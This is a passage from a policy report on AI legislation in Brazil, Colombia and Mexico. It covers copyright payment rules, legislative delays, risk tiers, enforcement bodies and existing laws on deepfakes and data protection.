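- Developers must publish a summary of the protected content they used, on a website that is easy to find.
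- Authors and other rights holders may forbid the use of their work in developing AI systems.
- Companies that use protected content to develop AI must pay for it. Rights holders can negotiate as a group, and the amount depends partly on the size of the company and the effect on competition.

Research organisations, museums, libraries and schools would be exempt if they obtained the works lawfully, used no more than they needed and had no commercial purpose. The right to payment would be limited to Brazilian and foreign rights holders who live in Brazil.

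The scheme depends on collective negotiation. If a developer paid 20 million reais for a collection of 50 million works, an equal split would give each work 40 centavos, less than the cost of contacting its author. An association of songwriters or newspapers could negotiate one price and distribute the money, as such bodies already do for music on the radio. The bill leaves the method for calculating payments to be decided later, so nobody yet knows whether a typical author would receive a meaningful amount.

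Industry groups, including the software association ABES, warned that the copyright rules "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible". They argued that developers cannot identify the owner of every text and image, and that companies would move training to countries where they would pay nothing. Rogério agreed that authors deserved protection but thought it belonged in the copyright statute, because putting it in an AI law would create conflicts between the two.

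Creators argue that their work is a raw material that AI developers should pay for. Costa compared it to iron, which metal manufacturers expect to pay for. Another Workers' Party senator, Randolfe Rodrigues, told the committee about a letter of support from artists including the musicians Gilberto Gil and Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. Creators also point out that a model trained on their songs or articles can compete with them for customers.

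The industry's warning is most convincing for Brazilian start-ups, which cannot easily train abroad, though linking payment to company size would soften the effect. It is less convincing for large foreign developers, which could afford to pay but would probably dispute whether the law covers training on servers outside Brazil. The disclosure rule is the greatest weakness for authors, because a summary that omits trade secrets may not reveal whether a particular book was in the training data. An author who cannot show that will struggle to claim payment.

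Without the bill, courts have to decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Brazil's copyright law dates from 1998 and has no explicit exception for training AI. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the use of its articles.

### Two years in the Chamber

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee with 34 full members for the bill on 4 April 2025, according to Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025). Luísa Canziani chairs it and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) set aside June to September 2025 for hearings, starting with the definition of AI and the possible models of regulation, so the deputies were reopening basic choices that the Senate had already made. The committee was still holding seminars on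 24 November, when it met in Fortaleza, according to *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative advisers.

In December 2025 the executive sent Congress its companion bill to cure the defect of initiative, which arose because a senator, rather than the executive, had proposed the ANPD's new role. The bill removed the risk that the Supreme Court would strike down that role after the law took effect, leaving companies in sectors without a regulator with duties but no supervisor. But it also gave the deputies a second text to combine with the first.

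Votes planned for May 2026 did not happen. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week, partly because Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By mid-July Congress had postponed the matter until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro kept promoting the bill during the campaign and said Brazil must not miss its opportunity in the new digital economy, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported.

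Political disputes, as well as procedure, have delayed the bill. Covington's *Brazil's Digital Policy Update* (2025) recounts how the Lula government failed to get a law on online disinformation, the "Fake News Bill", through Congress in 2023 and 2024. Any bill that touches social media revives the dispute over that law, and deputies could restore what the senators removed. Copyright divides two well-organised lobbies, and US pressure over Brazil's digital rules has made it riskier to offend technology companies. Yet few of those involved say they want no law at all. Even FIEMG (2025), Minas Gerais state's industry federation, complained that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty.

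Deputies had not voted on the AI bill by early December 2026, though the Chamber had passed a competition bill that would stop large platforms from favouring their own products and sent it to the Senate (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). The AI bill will survive the end of the legislature on 31 January 2027, but the Chamber's rules dissolve temporary committees then, including the bill's special committee. If the deputies do not vote by that date, the new Chamber will have to choose another route for the bill and possibly another rapporteur.

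### The rules that apply in the meantime

The bus driver in Recife already has some protection. The general data-protection law lets her request a review of any fully automated decision, explicitly including credit profiles. A 2011 law on credit histories entitles her to know the main criteria behind her score, subject to trade secrets. But in 2019 Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a person carry out the review, so the bank could respond to her request by running the program again.

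Children have gained more protection through Law 15.211 of 2025, the digital statute for children and adolescents. It applies to online products that children are likely to use, which would include many AI chatbots. It requires reliable age checks for content unsuitable for minors and bans using profiling or emotional analysis to target advertising at them. The ANPD enforces the law, which took effect in March 2026, and fines can reach 50 million reais per breach. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil One Step Away from Protecting Children Online* (2025) reported that every party in the Chamber except Novo supported the bill, but that technology companies succeeded in weakening some of the original proposals, including a duty of care towards children. The law shows that Congress can regulate these companies quickly when the aim is popular and narrow.

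Courts have also written rules on AI. In February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaign material and required labels on other AI-made content. Candidates who break the ban can lose the right to run or, if elected, their seat. Startupi described the court's requirements for the 2026 campaign as immediate and severe for companies, which had no general AI law to refer to. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, adopted risk-based rules for judges' own use of AI. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that platforms can be liable for more of what users post, and presumed them liable for illegal content in paid advertising or spread by networks of bots. The ruling partly fills the gap senators left when they removed recommendation algorithms, but it deals with illegal posts and does not require platforms to examine how their algorithms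 work.

Congress has also passed small changes, such as a 2025 law that increases the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. Other bills are pending. In August 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved PL 6706/25, which would amend Brazil's main internet law to say that data-protection rules apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The bill would mostly confirm existing law. Senado Notícias lists another bill, PL 846/2026, on how public bodies govern their use of AI.

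The pending bill that would help the driver most is one on the rights of AI consumers, which the same committee approved in June. It would require audits for algorithmic discrimination and give people a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). She could get her score reviewed without having to show that a loan is an essential service.

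## What would Colombia's AI bills do, and what became of them?

The Colombian government's AI bill, PL 043/2025, would have restricted a few uses of AI, placed duties on high-risk systems and made the science ministry the national AI authority. It lapsed in June 2026 without a debate. A rival bill to promote AI, PL 42/2025, stalled the same month because its committee was one vote short of a quorum. Colombia does have a narrow criminal law on impersonation with AI and a Constitutional Court ruling on judges who use chatbots.

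### Many bills, few laws

A Universidad de los Andes database listed 28 AI-related bills before Congress in March 2026, according to the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026). Some proposed general AI laws, and others covered a single field, such as traffic or the courts. Nobody seems to have counted how many lapsed when the legislature ended that June. But the first-debate deadline makes it hard for ordinary bills to survive, and statutory bills cannot carry over to the next legislature, as Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletin Informativo LexTIC No.1* (2025) explains.

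An earlier government AI bill probably failed because it missed the deadline at the end of the legislative year. The science and ICT (information and communication technologies) ministers filed it on 7 May 2025, six weeks before the deadline, Análisis Urbano reported. *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley Número 442* (2025), a senators' report dated 16 June and printed in the Gaceta del Congreso, the official gazette, appears to discuss the same bill. The gazette printed a second report on Bill 442 dated 18 June, two days before the deadline. The ministers filed a new text in July.

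### What the government's bill would have required

Three ministers and 29 members of Congress filed PL 043/2025 on 28 July 2025. Carlos Julio González Villa, the senator behind the neurotechnology bill, was among them. The rapporteurs, Senator Pedro Flórez and the deputy Gerson Montaño, recommended PL 043/2025 with changes that December, in a report published in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025).

The bill had four risk tiers modelled on the EU's. The top tier, "critical risk", covered subliminal manipulation that causes serious harm, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time facial recognition in public places without a judge's permission. These restrictions were weaker than bans, because the listed systems only "may be classified" as critical, and even a critical system could operate for scientific research or a technical pilot under independent ethical supervision.

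The high-risk tier covered much the same areas as the EU's. The national authority would have drawn up the exact list of uses after a public consultation. Anyone using a high-risk system would have had to assess its impact before putting it into service, after any substantial change and at least once a year. The assessment had to cover data quality, accuracy, the risk of discrimination and human oversight. The areas included decisions on public benefits but not on private loans, so credit scoring for private loans would have counted as high-risk only if the authority added it.

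The science ministry, MinCiencias, was to be that authority. It could issue binding opinions on a system's level of risk, but other bodies would impose penalties. Fines could reach 3,000 monthly minimum wages, about a million US dollars at 2025 values, and could be repeated while the breach continued. Authorities could also suspend a system for up to two years or block access to it in Colombia. Penalties would be a last resort except in cases of serious harm, imminent risk or intent, and would apply only to private parties. Suspected breaches by public bodies would go to the Procuraduría, which disciplines officials.

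The article on penalties had a drafting error. Its first infringement was operating a system of "unacceptable risk", but the bill has no such category and calls its top tier "critical". Asobancaria, the banks' association, pointed this out in its comments to the Mesa. The rapporteurs had rewritten the article without correcting the term, so a company facing the most serious charge could have argued that no such offence existed.

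Colombia's bill focused more on workers than the Chilean or Brazilian ones did. An employer whose AI system could displace staff or substantially change their jobs would have had to adopt a plan to move or train them, and the labour ministry would have checked compliance. If an insurer in Medellín introduced a chatbot that could do the work of 40 of its 60 claims staff, the chatbot itself would have needed little more than a notice that it is a machine, but the insurer would have needed a plan for the 40 people. The duty did not depend on the system's risk tier, which makes sense because a harmless program can still replace someone. However, the bill did not prohibit dismissals or set a minimum standard for the training, so the insurer could have offered a short course and then dismissed all 40.

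The rapporteurs reduced the bill's cost and made parts of it stricter. To satisfy the finance ministry, they made several spending commitments optional. They also softened the duties on education, partly to protect university autonomy.

| Subject | Bill as filed in July 2025 | Rapporteurs' text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research programmes and funds | The government would promote them | The government may create them |
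| Tax benefits | Criteria to give AI projects priority | Deleted |
| AI education at all levels | Ministries would design and run programmes | Ministries may do so |
| High-risk systems in regulatory sandboxes | Testing allowed | Testing required |
| Criminal law | Government to propose new offences within 12 months | Deleted |
| Infringements | Only if a company persisted after a warning | No prior warning needed, though penalties remained a last resort |

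The change to the sandbox rules mattered most to companies. Under Chile's and Brazil's bills, most high-risk systems can reach the market without official permission, whereas compulsory testing in Colombia would have come close to a permit system, run by a technical committee that did not yet exist. A developer in a sandbox would have been liable for harm to others only if it broke the agreed testing plan. Asobancaria asked whether people harmed by a test that followed the plan could still sue under ordinary law, and the rapporteurs did not answer this in their text.

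### The objections of the multi-stakeholder group

The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor is a discussion group that the Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado have run since October 2023. Its coordinators, Juan David Gutiérrez and Sandra Ortiz, sent Congress its proposals on 26 March 2026. More than 500 people have taken part in its sessions, including officials, academics and representatives of companies and trade unions. But the proposals came mainly from one online session in October 2025, which began with 135 people and ended with 35, so any consensus the Mesa reports is agreement within a small working group.

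Participants agreed most widely that MinCiencias should not be the national authority. The ministry exists to promote innovation, so it would have judged the risks of projects it also encouraged. They added that it lacked specialist staff, testing equipment and a dedicated budget, and that each change of government could alter its decisions. They also objected to its power to issue "binding recommendations", because a recommendation is by definition not binding.

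The conflict of interest is a serious problem, but the group's solution, an autonomous technical agency, would have been hard to fund. One professor estimated that it would cost 14 billion pesos a year, roughly 3.5 million US dollars. That is little for a national regulator, but the finance ministry had just resisted much vaguer commitments. More realistically, the working group on governance also suggested leaving enforcement to an existing body such as the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, which already supervises data protection, consumer rights and competition. But the rapporteurs had deleted the article that described the Superintendencia's role, so their chapter on penalties mentions only "competent authorities".

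The group also wanted a short, closed list of prohibited practices. Companies would then know what was illegal, and officials would have less freedom to decide what counts as critical risk. A member from the judiciary feared that the exception for research could allow systems that violate the essence of a fundamental right. A closed list would not have solved that problem unless Congress also narrowed the exception.

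Members disagreed about how strict the law should be. Some wanted risk management to be voluntary at first. Others thought the maximum fine was too low for large companies, since the EU can fine them up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover. Most rejected a proposal for quotas of human workers in companies that adopt AI, calling it "very intrusive", but the group did want unions involved in retraining plans. It also proposed adding chapters on gender equality, stress caused by technology at work, and elections, though one member had complained that the bill already pursued too many aims without setting priorities.

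The rapporteurs' text already contained a few of the corrections the group wanted, such as a definition of AI that no longer called it a "discipline". It kept MinCiencias as the authority and left the risk tiers unchanged. The ministries and committees do not appear to have replied to the March proposals.

### How the government's bill lapsed

President Petro's government had requested urgency for the bill on 8 September 2025. This allowed the Sixth Committees of both chambers, which handle technology and education, to hold the first debate together. Under Article 163 of the constitution, a president who insists on urgency can also make a committee take up the bill before any other business. Petro seems not to have used this power effectively, since the Senate committee's agendas in June 2026 were full of other bills.

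Its agendas for 2 and 9 June did not include the government's bill (Gaceta del Congreso, 2026). On 9 June Senator Guido Echeverri said the science ministry's bill had "fortunately" not received the passage the ministry wanted. This fits Lozano's account that the bill was never debated, so it lapsed despite its favourable report.

Obstruction by the opposition does not fully explain this. The chairs of both Sixth Committees, Alex Flórez in the Senate and Haiver Rincón in the Chamber, had signed the bill and had considerable influence over the agenda. But only five of the Senate committee's 13 members had signed it. The chairs may have left it off the agenda because they expected to lose the vote.

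### The rival bill and the missing vote

PL 42/2025 came from the small Christian party MIRA and Esteban Quintero of Centro Democrático, a right-wing party then in opposition. Its rapporteurs, Quintero and MIRA's Carlos Guevara, recommended it in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley Número 42* (2025). Guevara told the committee that the bill was not meant to regulate AI. It would give start-ups and researchers state support, encourage a semiconductor industry and create a National AI Council. He argued that countries in the region had copied European laws that Europe was now retreating from.

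His colleagues supported the bill for contradictory reasons. Gustavo Moreno wanted "red lines" against faked voices and images, which he said were circulating in the presidential campaign. Echeverri liked the bill because it did not regulate. The amendments read out that morning partly accommodated both. They added a risk-based approach as a principle and required any burden on companies to be proportionate, but they also limited the council to giving non-binding advice, with no staff of its own and no extra money.

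This undermined Guevara's main argument. He had complained that the government's 2025 AI policy, CONPES 4144, had not been implemented because no institution acted as its "control tower". A council with no money or authority would probably have struggled to get it implemented too.

The committee needed seven senators present to decide. On 9 June, its first vote on the rapporteurs' recommendation drew only six votes. After a short recess, Julio Elías arrived and the recommendation passed 7 to 0. When the secretary called the vote on the articles, Elías had left and the count was six again, so the chair suspended the vote.

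All five senators who had signed the government's bill missed these votes, although they had voted on other matters earlier that morning. Echeverri and Guevara accused the government's allies of breaking the quorum on purpose, and Moreno said Elías had left after a phone call. The minutes are good evidence of a walkout but don't show who called Elías or why. Quintero said ministry advisers had blocked another of his bills in the same way about a year before.

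The committee had until 20 June to finish. There is no sign that it did, and if it didn't, PL 42/2025 lapsed too. Both sides wanted state support for AI and some attention to risk, so they had enough in common to combine their texts. Senator Soledad Tamayo regretted that nobody had managed to do so.

### Does an AI law have to be statutory?

Article 152 of the constitution requires a statutory law to regulate fundamental rights. The Constitutional Court reads this requirement narrowly because almost any law affects some fundamental right. Congress needs a statutory law to regulate the core of a right or its structure as a whole, but not for every rule that affects a right.

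The government filed PL 043/2025 as an ordinary bill. One contributor to the Mesa objected that the bill's rules on automated processing could change the basic structure of data protection, citing judgment C-687 of 2002, in which the Constitutional Court struck down a rule on personal data because Congress had put it in an ordinary law. The Mesa listed the question as unresolved.

Most of the bill probably did not need the harder procedure. Duties to keep documents, test accuracy or label deepfakes regulate companies, which Colombia often does through ordinary laws. The facial recognition rule is more likely to have needed it, because it sets out when the state may identify people in public and so directly limits their privacy. A new general right to challenge automated decisions would also be risky in an ordinary law, since it would overlap with the data-protection statute.

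The statutory route avoids this risk because the Constitutional Court reviews the text in advance, but the single-legislature deadline is hard to meet. PL 154/2024, a Chamber bill, took this route and did not pass by its June 2025 deadline. Congress met the deadline for the data-protection laws of 2008 and 2012, but both had a narrower subject than AI as a whole. The safest plan would be to put company duties in an ordinary law and rights over personal data in a short statutory one, so that the ordinary law could still take effect if the statutory one failed.

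### The AI rules Colombia already has

Law 2502 of July 2025 allows a heavier penalty for criminal impersonation when the offender uses AI. Impersonating someone for gain or to cause harm was already an offence under Article 296 of the criminal code. The new law has limited effect because the basic penalty is only a fine, and Article 296 applies only where the conduct is not a different crime. Someone who clones a woman's voice to empty her bank account, for example, would face the much heavier penalties for fraud or theft. The law is most useful against harmful impersonation that does not fit another offence.

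The Constitutional Court's ruling T-323 of 2024 concerned a child with autism whose mother wanted a health insurer to waive fees and pay for transport to therapy. A judge in Cartagena ruled for the child on appeal and included in his judgment the questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. The Constitutional Court had to determine whether he had violated the right to a fair trial by using ChatGPT to make the decision.

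The Court held that he had not, because he had reached his decision on legal grounds before he consulted the chatbot. It also warned that such tools can invent facts and reproduce prejudice. Judges may use them for support, but they must disclose the use, check the answers and protect personal data, and they may not let the tools interpret the law or assess evidence for them. The Court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, to issue guidance, and the Consejo did so in December 2024. Contributors from the judiciary later asked Congress to respect this guidance in PL 043/2025, because they worried that a ministry would otherwise supervise how judges work.

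Public bodies may already have further duties. Ruling T-067 of 2025, about the source code of a government Covid app, treated transparency about algorithms as part of the right to public information, and led the ombudsman and the Procuraduría to issue a joint directive. One contributor to the Mesa thought this directive might already require the impact assessments in Article 6 of the government's bill, at least from public bodies.

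### Proposals since the 2026 elections

A new Congress took office on 20 July 2026, and President Abelardo de la Espriella took office on 7 August. It is not yet clear whether he wants binding duties for companies that use AI.

In July, Centro Democrático drafted a bill on AI and work, *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026). Its title nearly matches that of a 2023 Senate bill, PL 130/2023, so it may be another attempt at that proposal. In June, Guevara told the committee that AI would be a priority for MIRA in the new Congress. The general AI bills that legislators had filed by October all need a first debate by 20 June 2027.

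## What has Mexico's Congress proposed on AI, and what has it passed?

Mexico has no general AI law, and no proposal for one is known to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026. In November, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a narrower reform to stop AI from re-identifying people in anonymised data, as Robles de la Rosa (2026) reported in *Aprueba Senado protección a datos personas en ámbito digital*. The governing coalition has enough votes to change the constitution, but President Claudia Sheinbaum has not made a general AI law a priority and plans to start with public forums in 2027.

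### Does Congress need a new power?

Several legislators want to add AI to Article 73 of the constitution, which lists Congress's powers. Iraís Reyes, a deputy from the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano, proposed a new fraction in July 2025, according to the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the Chamber of Deputies' official gazette. The Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026) lists another initiative on Article 73 and AI from March 2026. La Verdad reported that in August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena in the Chamber, presented an amendment to fraction XVII to the Permanent Commission, which sits while Congress is in recess.

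Lawyers disagree about whether any of this is necessary. A column from the magazine *Proceso*, republished as Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026), argues that Congress already has the power it needs, because fraction XVII has covered information and communication technologies since 2013. The Supreme Court has held that constitutional terms can cover things their drafters did not imagine. Congress's power over commerce includes online commerce, which nobody foresaw in 1917, so its power over information technology should include AI.

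The column also argues that Congress should pass a federal law rather than a general law. The Supreme Court allows a general law only where the constitution already treats the subject as shared between levels of government. According to the column, AI gives them nothing to divide because models work the same way everywhere in the country. It warns against 32 definitions of AI, 32 authorities and 32 sets of penalties. Under a federal law, states could still punish people who use AI to commit crimes.

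In *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, Flores Alcántara (2026) prefers a general law based on cooperation between the levels of government. Senator Rolando Zapata, who chairs the Senate's special committee on AI, also wants a general law, according to *From Data to Principles* (Garduño, 2025).

Whether a federal law or a general law is better depends on whom it is meant to bind. Suppose a town council in Puebla buys a program that decides who gets a permit for a market stall. A federal law could require the company that sells the program to test it for bias. But permits are a municipal matter, so Congress would find it harder to make the council review refusals or to name the state body that supervises it. A general law could do both, if the constitution allowed it.

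Jiménez's amendment might not solve this problem. Fraction XVII gives Congress federal powers over subjects such as telecommunications and the post. Congress's power to divide a subject among the levels of government, as with environmental protection, is usually explicit in the constitution. Adding "the use and implementation" of AI to fraction XVII would therefore confirm that Congress can pass a federal law, which it can probably do already, but would not clearly authorise the general law that Zapata wants.

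### The main proposals

Members of Congress have filed dozens of AI initiatives since 2020, and their titles show how unsettled the constitutional question is. Jiménez proposed a *federal* law in April 2025, according to the Gaceta Parlamentaria, more than a year before she asked for the power to legislate on AI. Guerra Mena (2025) proposed a *general* law, the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, covering the public and private sectors. Ruiz (2026) proposed a *national* law, a third type that applies the same rules throughout the country and also needs a basis in the constitution. Her preamble focuses on public administration, where she expects AI to improve services but warns of bias.

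Other initiatives are narrower. One in the Gaceta Parlamentaria of March 2026 concerns AI copies of a person's voice, face and gestures. According to the initiative, data-protection law is no longer enough because these copies now harm the person they represent, not only her data. AI was also one of ten subjects in Sheinbaum's proposed electoral reform, according to the slides in Gobierno de México's *Reforma Electoral* (2026).

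| Aim | Proposal | Sponsor and date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to legislate | New fraction in Article 73 | Iraís Reyes (Movimiento Ciudadano), July 2025 | No known vote | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| Power to legislate | AI added to Article 73, fraction XVII | Gabriela Jiménez (Morena), August 2026 | No known vote | La Verdad |
| Framework law | Federal law on ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI | Gabriela Jiménez (Morena), April 2025 | No known vote | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
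| Framework law | General law on the ethical and technological development of AI | Óscar Bautista (Green Party), September 2025 | No known vote | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| Framework law | General law on the use and control of AI | Juanita Guerra (Green Party), December 2025 | No known vote | Guerra Mena |
| Framework law | National AI law | Karina Ruiz (Morena), February 2026 | In committee in July 2026 | Ruiz |
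| Framework law | General law on the regulation and ethical use of AI | Ana Isabel González and Mónica Sandoval (PRI), June 2026 | No known vote | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| Voice and likeness | Rules on AI copies of a person | March 2026 | No known vote | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| Elections | AI as part of the electoral reform | President Sheinbaum, February 2026 | Failed | Gobierno de México |
| Personal data | "Effective anonymisation" | Senate, November 2026 | Passed the Senate; in the Chamber | Robles de la Rosa |

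The deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez are preparing another AI bill, according to Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that Claudia Rivera Vivanco, a Morena deputy, has asked her party to start committee work on her AI bill, which would require transparency and safeguards against corruption.

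### The Senate's draft

The fullest recent proposal came from the Senate after ten months of consultations with experts, and El Cronista has described its contents. It sorts infringements into three levels: minor, serious and very serious. Penalties range from a public reprimand to the permanent closure of a platform or service, with fines and suspensions in between. The very serious level includes:

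- using AI to manipulate people's thinking, politics or elections for purposes contrary to democratic principles;
- operating autonomous systems capable of causing serious harm to people;
- developing tools designed mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation.

These levels differ from the risk tiers in the other three countries' bills, which classify uses of AI before any breach occurs. If a company in Monterrey used a program to filter job applications, the three levels would determine how severely an authority could punish it for a breach, but not what records it had to keep or how it had to test the program. The draft may have separate rules on this, since the news site Vocero reported that high-risk systems were among the subjects the committee had studied.

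Two of the prohibitions are too broad as described. Self-driving lorries and surgical robots can both cause serious harm, but the law should not forbid a hospital to use a robot that works safely. The phrase "contrary to democratic principles" is worse, because an official could apply it to a campaign video she disliked. A ban on faking a candidate's words, for example, would be easier to apply fairly.

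The rule on fraud may be too narrow. A criminal could use an ordinary app to clone a man's voice, then call his mother in Guadalajara and beg her in that voice to pay a ransom, while her son is safe at work. The caller would be committing a crime under existing law. But the app's developer could escape the prohibition by saying that it designed the product mainly for dubbing films, even if it had ignored obvious signs of abuse.

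The draft treats harm to women and girls more strictly. It prohibits practices that cause them serious harm, either intentionally or "as a foreseeable result" of the practices' design, and it explicitly lists nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Under this test, the developer of an app that puts women's faces into pornographic films could be responsible even if it advertised the app for something else. Senators could reasonably apply the same test to voice cloning and fraud.

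A new National AI Authority would coordinate policy, issue certifications, impose penalties and publish yearly reports on emerging risks. It would have an advisory council with members from government, business, universities and civil society, and an observatory to detect bias against women and vulnerable groups. The draft also offers tax incentives, loans and guarantee funds to AI projects, and it defines neurorights. Federal, state and municipal bodies would have to train their staff in the ethical use of AI. The choice between a federal and a general law matters for duties like this one, because a federal law would be a doubtful basis for giving orders to municipalities.

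Zapata had described the planned law to Vocero as "essential, elementary and basic", with a separate national strategy for the government to carry out. A law with an authority, a council, an observatory and a fund is not basic, and each of these bodies would need money every year.

The bill may change considerably, because Zapata's committee was still drafting it in October 2026, according to HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026). At an event about Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, Zapata said that legislators should understand these tools before writing rules for them. The four outside speakers named in the article represented Claude, the bank Santander, the education company Platzi and the medical-appointments firm Doctoralia. Claude's representative argued that rules from countries such as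 the United States and Japan would not necessarily suit Mexico.

Groups other than companies also have access to the senators. The Mexican Academy of Communication had 12 of its members review a Senate AI bill and sent back 58 proposals, Quadratín reported in November.

### Who would enforce an AI law?

The draft would make the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT) the federal government's technical and operational arm for AI. The agency already exists, although El Cronista lists it among the bodies the law would create. Congress created it at Sheinbaum's request in late 2024, and it began work in January 2025. It has the rank of a ministry, and its head answers to the president. It develops the government's digital services, simplifies official procedures and sets telecommunications policy.

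An AI law would also depend on data protection, which Mexico has likewise put under the executive. Until 2025, an autonomous body called INAI supervised personal data and access to public information. The Senate chose its seven commissioners for seven-year terms, and the president could not dismiss them. A constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished INAI and several other autonomous regulators. A new law on personal data held by companies took effect in March 2025 and gave INAI's supervisory work to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government.

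Critics object that the government now supervises itself. If a federal hospital leaks a patient's records, the patient has to complain to a ministry whose head serves in the same cabinet as the health minister. AI would make this problem worse, because federal bodies are likely to be among the largest users of systems that decide on benefits, taxes and policing. The conflict of interest is smaller when the ministry investigates a private company, though a firm with government contacts might still hope for leniency.

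The government replied that INAI was expensive, duplicated work that ministries could do and had failed to stop corruption. It also said that people would keep their rights and could still go to court. Autonomy had given INAI less protection than its supporters hoped. In 2023 it could not hold plenary sessions for months because the Senate had left seats vacant and INAI lacked a quorum. That is a reason to find a better way of filling vacancies, but it does not show that a ministry will investigate its own government's mistakes.

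One improvement in the new data law is that people can object when a company uses their data in a fully automated process that evaluates them and significantly affects their interests. A bank customer who was refused a loan by a program could use this right today, without an AI law. But she would have to know that no human took part in the decision, and her complaint would go to the ministry.

The proposed AI authority would be difficult to make independent, because the coalition that would have to vote for it has just abolished most independent bodies. Congress could still give the authority's head a fixed term, require it to publish its decisions and let courts review them quickly, all without creating a new autonomous institution.

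### What Congress and the states have passed

The anonymisation reform that senators approved in November addresses a weakness in data law. When records omit names but include birth date, postcode and sex, someone can often recover the names by matching the records with another list. AI makes matching faster and can infer facts that people never disclosed, as Zapata told the Senate. Under the reform's new concept of "effective anonymisation", removing names would no longer be enough if AI could identify people from the remaining data. A similar rule might have helped Guido Girardi answer Emotiv's anonymisation defence in Chile.

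The Chamber of Deputies still has to approve the reform. The unanimous vote suggests that it will meet little opposition there, and that the parties can agree on AI legislation when it is short and creates no new agency.

Of the laws already in force, the most useful against AI abuse is the *Ley Olimpia*, a set of reforms named after the activist Olimpia Coral Melo. Congress passed the federal version in 2021, before the current debate on AI. It made sharing intimate sexual images of an adult without consent a crime punishable by three to six years in prison. The accompanying definition of digital violence covers "real or simulated" images, but the article of the criminal code does not mention simulated ones. The article does punish anyone who "produces" such images. Prosecutors can argue that this includes producing them with AI, though an explicit reference to deepfakes would settle the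 question.

State legislatures have been more active than Congress. By August 2026 they had received about 200 AI initiatives and approved 39 of them, according to El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026). Only two states define AI. The lack of a definition matters most in criminal law, where a defendant can argue that ordinary photo-editing software is not AI and the judge has no legal definition to settle the question.

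The state congress of San Luis Potosí changed the criminal code to punish the misuse of AI. The reform is known as the *Ley Serrano*, after the deputy Héctor Serrano. Journalists and the local group Ciudadanos Observando demanded its repeal because they feared for freedom of expression. The law was still in force in June 2026, according to Pulso San Luis' *Exigen dictamen contra 'Ley Serrano' antes del fin de periodo ordinario*. The state's governor, Ricardo Gallardo, then proposed repealing it. In July, Serrano blamed a media campaign against him and called his reform a forerunner of the national debate, according to Pulso San Luis' *"El tiempo nos dará la razón", dice Serrano tras fallida ley*. It is unclear whether the state congress has completed the repeal.

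### Why the majority has not acted

Morena and its allies, the Green Party and the Labour Party, can pass almost anything they agree on. In the year to spring 2026, they quickly approved priority reforms including a 40-hour working week, a general water law and measures on extortion and femicide, according to the consultancy Integralia (2026). Congress rarely moves that fast on an individual legislator's initiative. It approved only 55 of the roughly 1,900 initiatives that legislators filed between February and April 2026. *Acumula la Cámara de Diputados pendientes en delitos cibernéticos, IA y reclutamiento* (Melgar, 2026) reports that AI legislation was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies in August, while the executive's bills dominated the agenda.

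The main reason for the delay is probably that Sheinbaum has not sent Congress a general AI bill. Her coalition's legislators have produced at least five competing initiatives, and without a signal from the president, none has clear priority. Zapata, who was elected for the opposition PRI, leads the committee doing the most work on a common text. The majority has little incentive to give him credit for a national law.

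The electoral reform, her only proposal that mentioned AI, was the executive's only defeat in the period Integralia reviewed. The dispute was mainly about changes to proportional representation and cuts to the number of legislators, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support AI rules have. With the reform defeated, Congress has probably lost a chance to regulate deepfakes before the 2027 campaign, because the constitution forbids fundamental changes to electoral law once the electoral process has begun.

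Sheinbaum also has reason to fear accusations of censorship. Her April 2025 telecommunications bill would have let the ATDT block digital platforms, but the government dropped that article after opponents called it a tool for silencing critics. When she announced in June 2026 that she wanted to regulate AI and social media, she promised to do so without censorship, as Mercado (2026) reported in *Sheinbaum va por regular uso de IA y redes sociales*. She also has reason to be cautious because the North American trade agreement restricts some digital rules.

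Sheinbaum's language has become firmer since then, but her timetable is still vague. In September she called for a national debate, according to Tribuna's *Claudia Sheinbaum plantea debate nacional para regular el uso de la IA* (2026). On 3 December she said that regulation was "indispensable" and that forums with specialists and legislators would begin the following year, according to Gutierrez's *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026).

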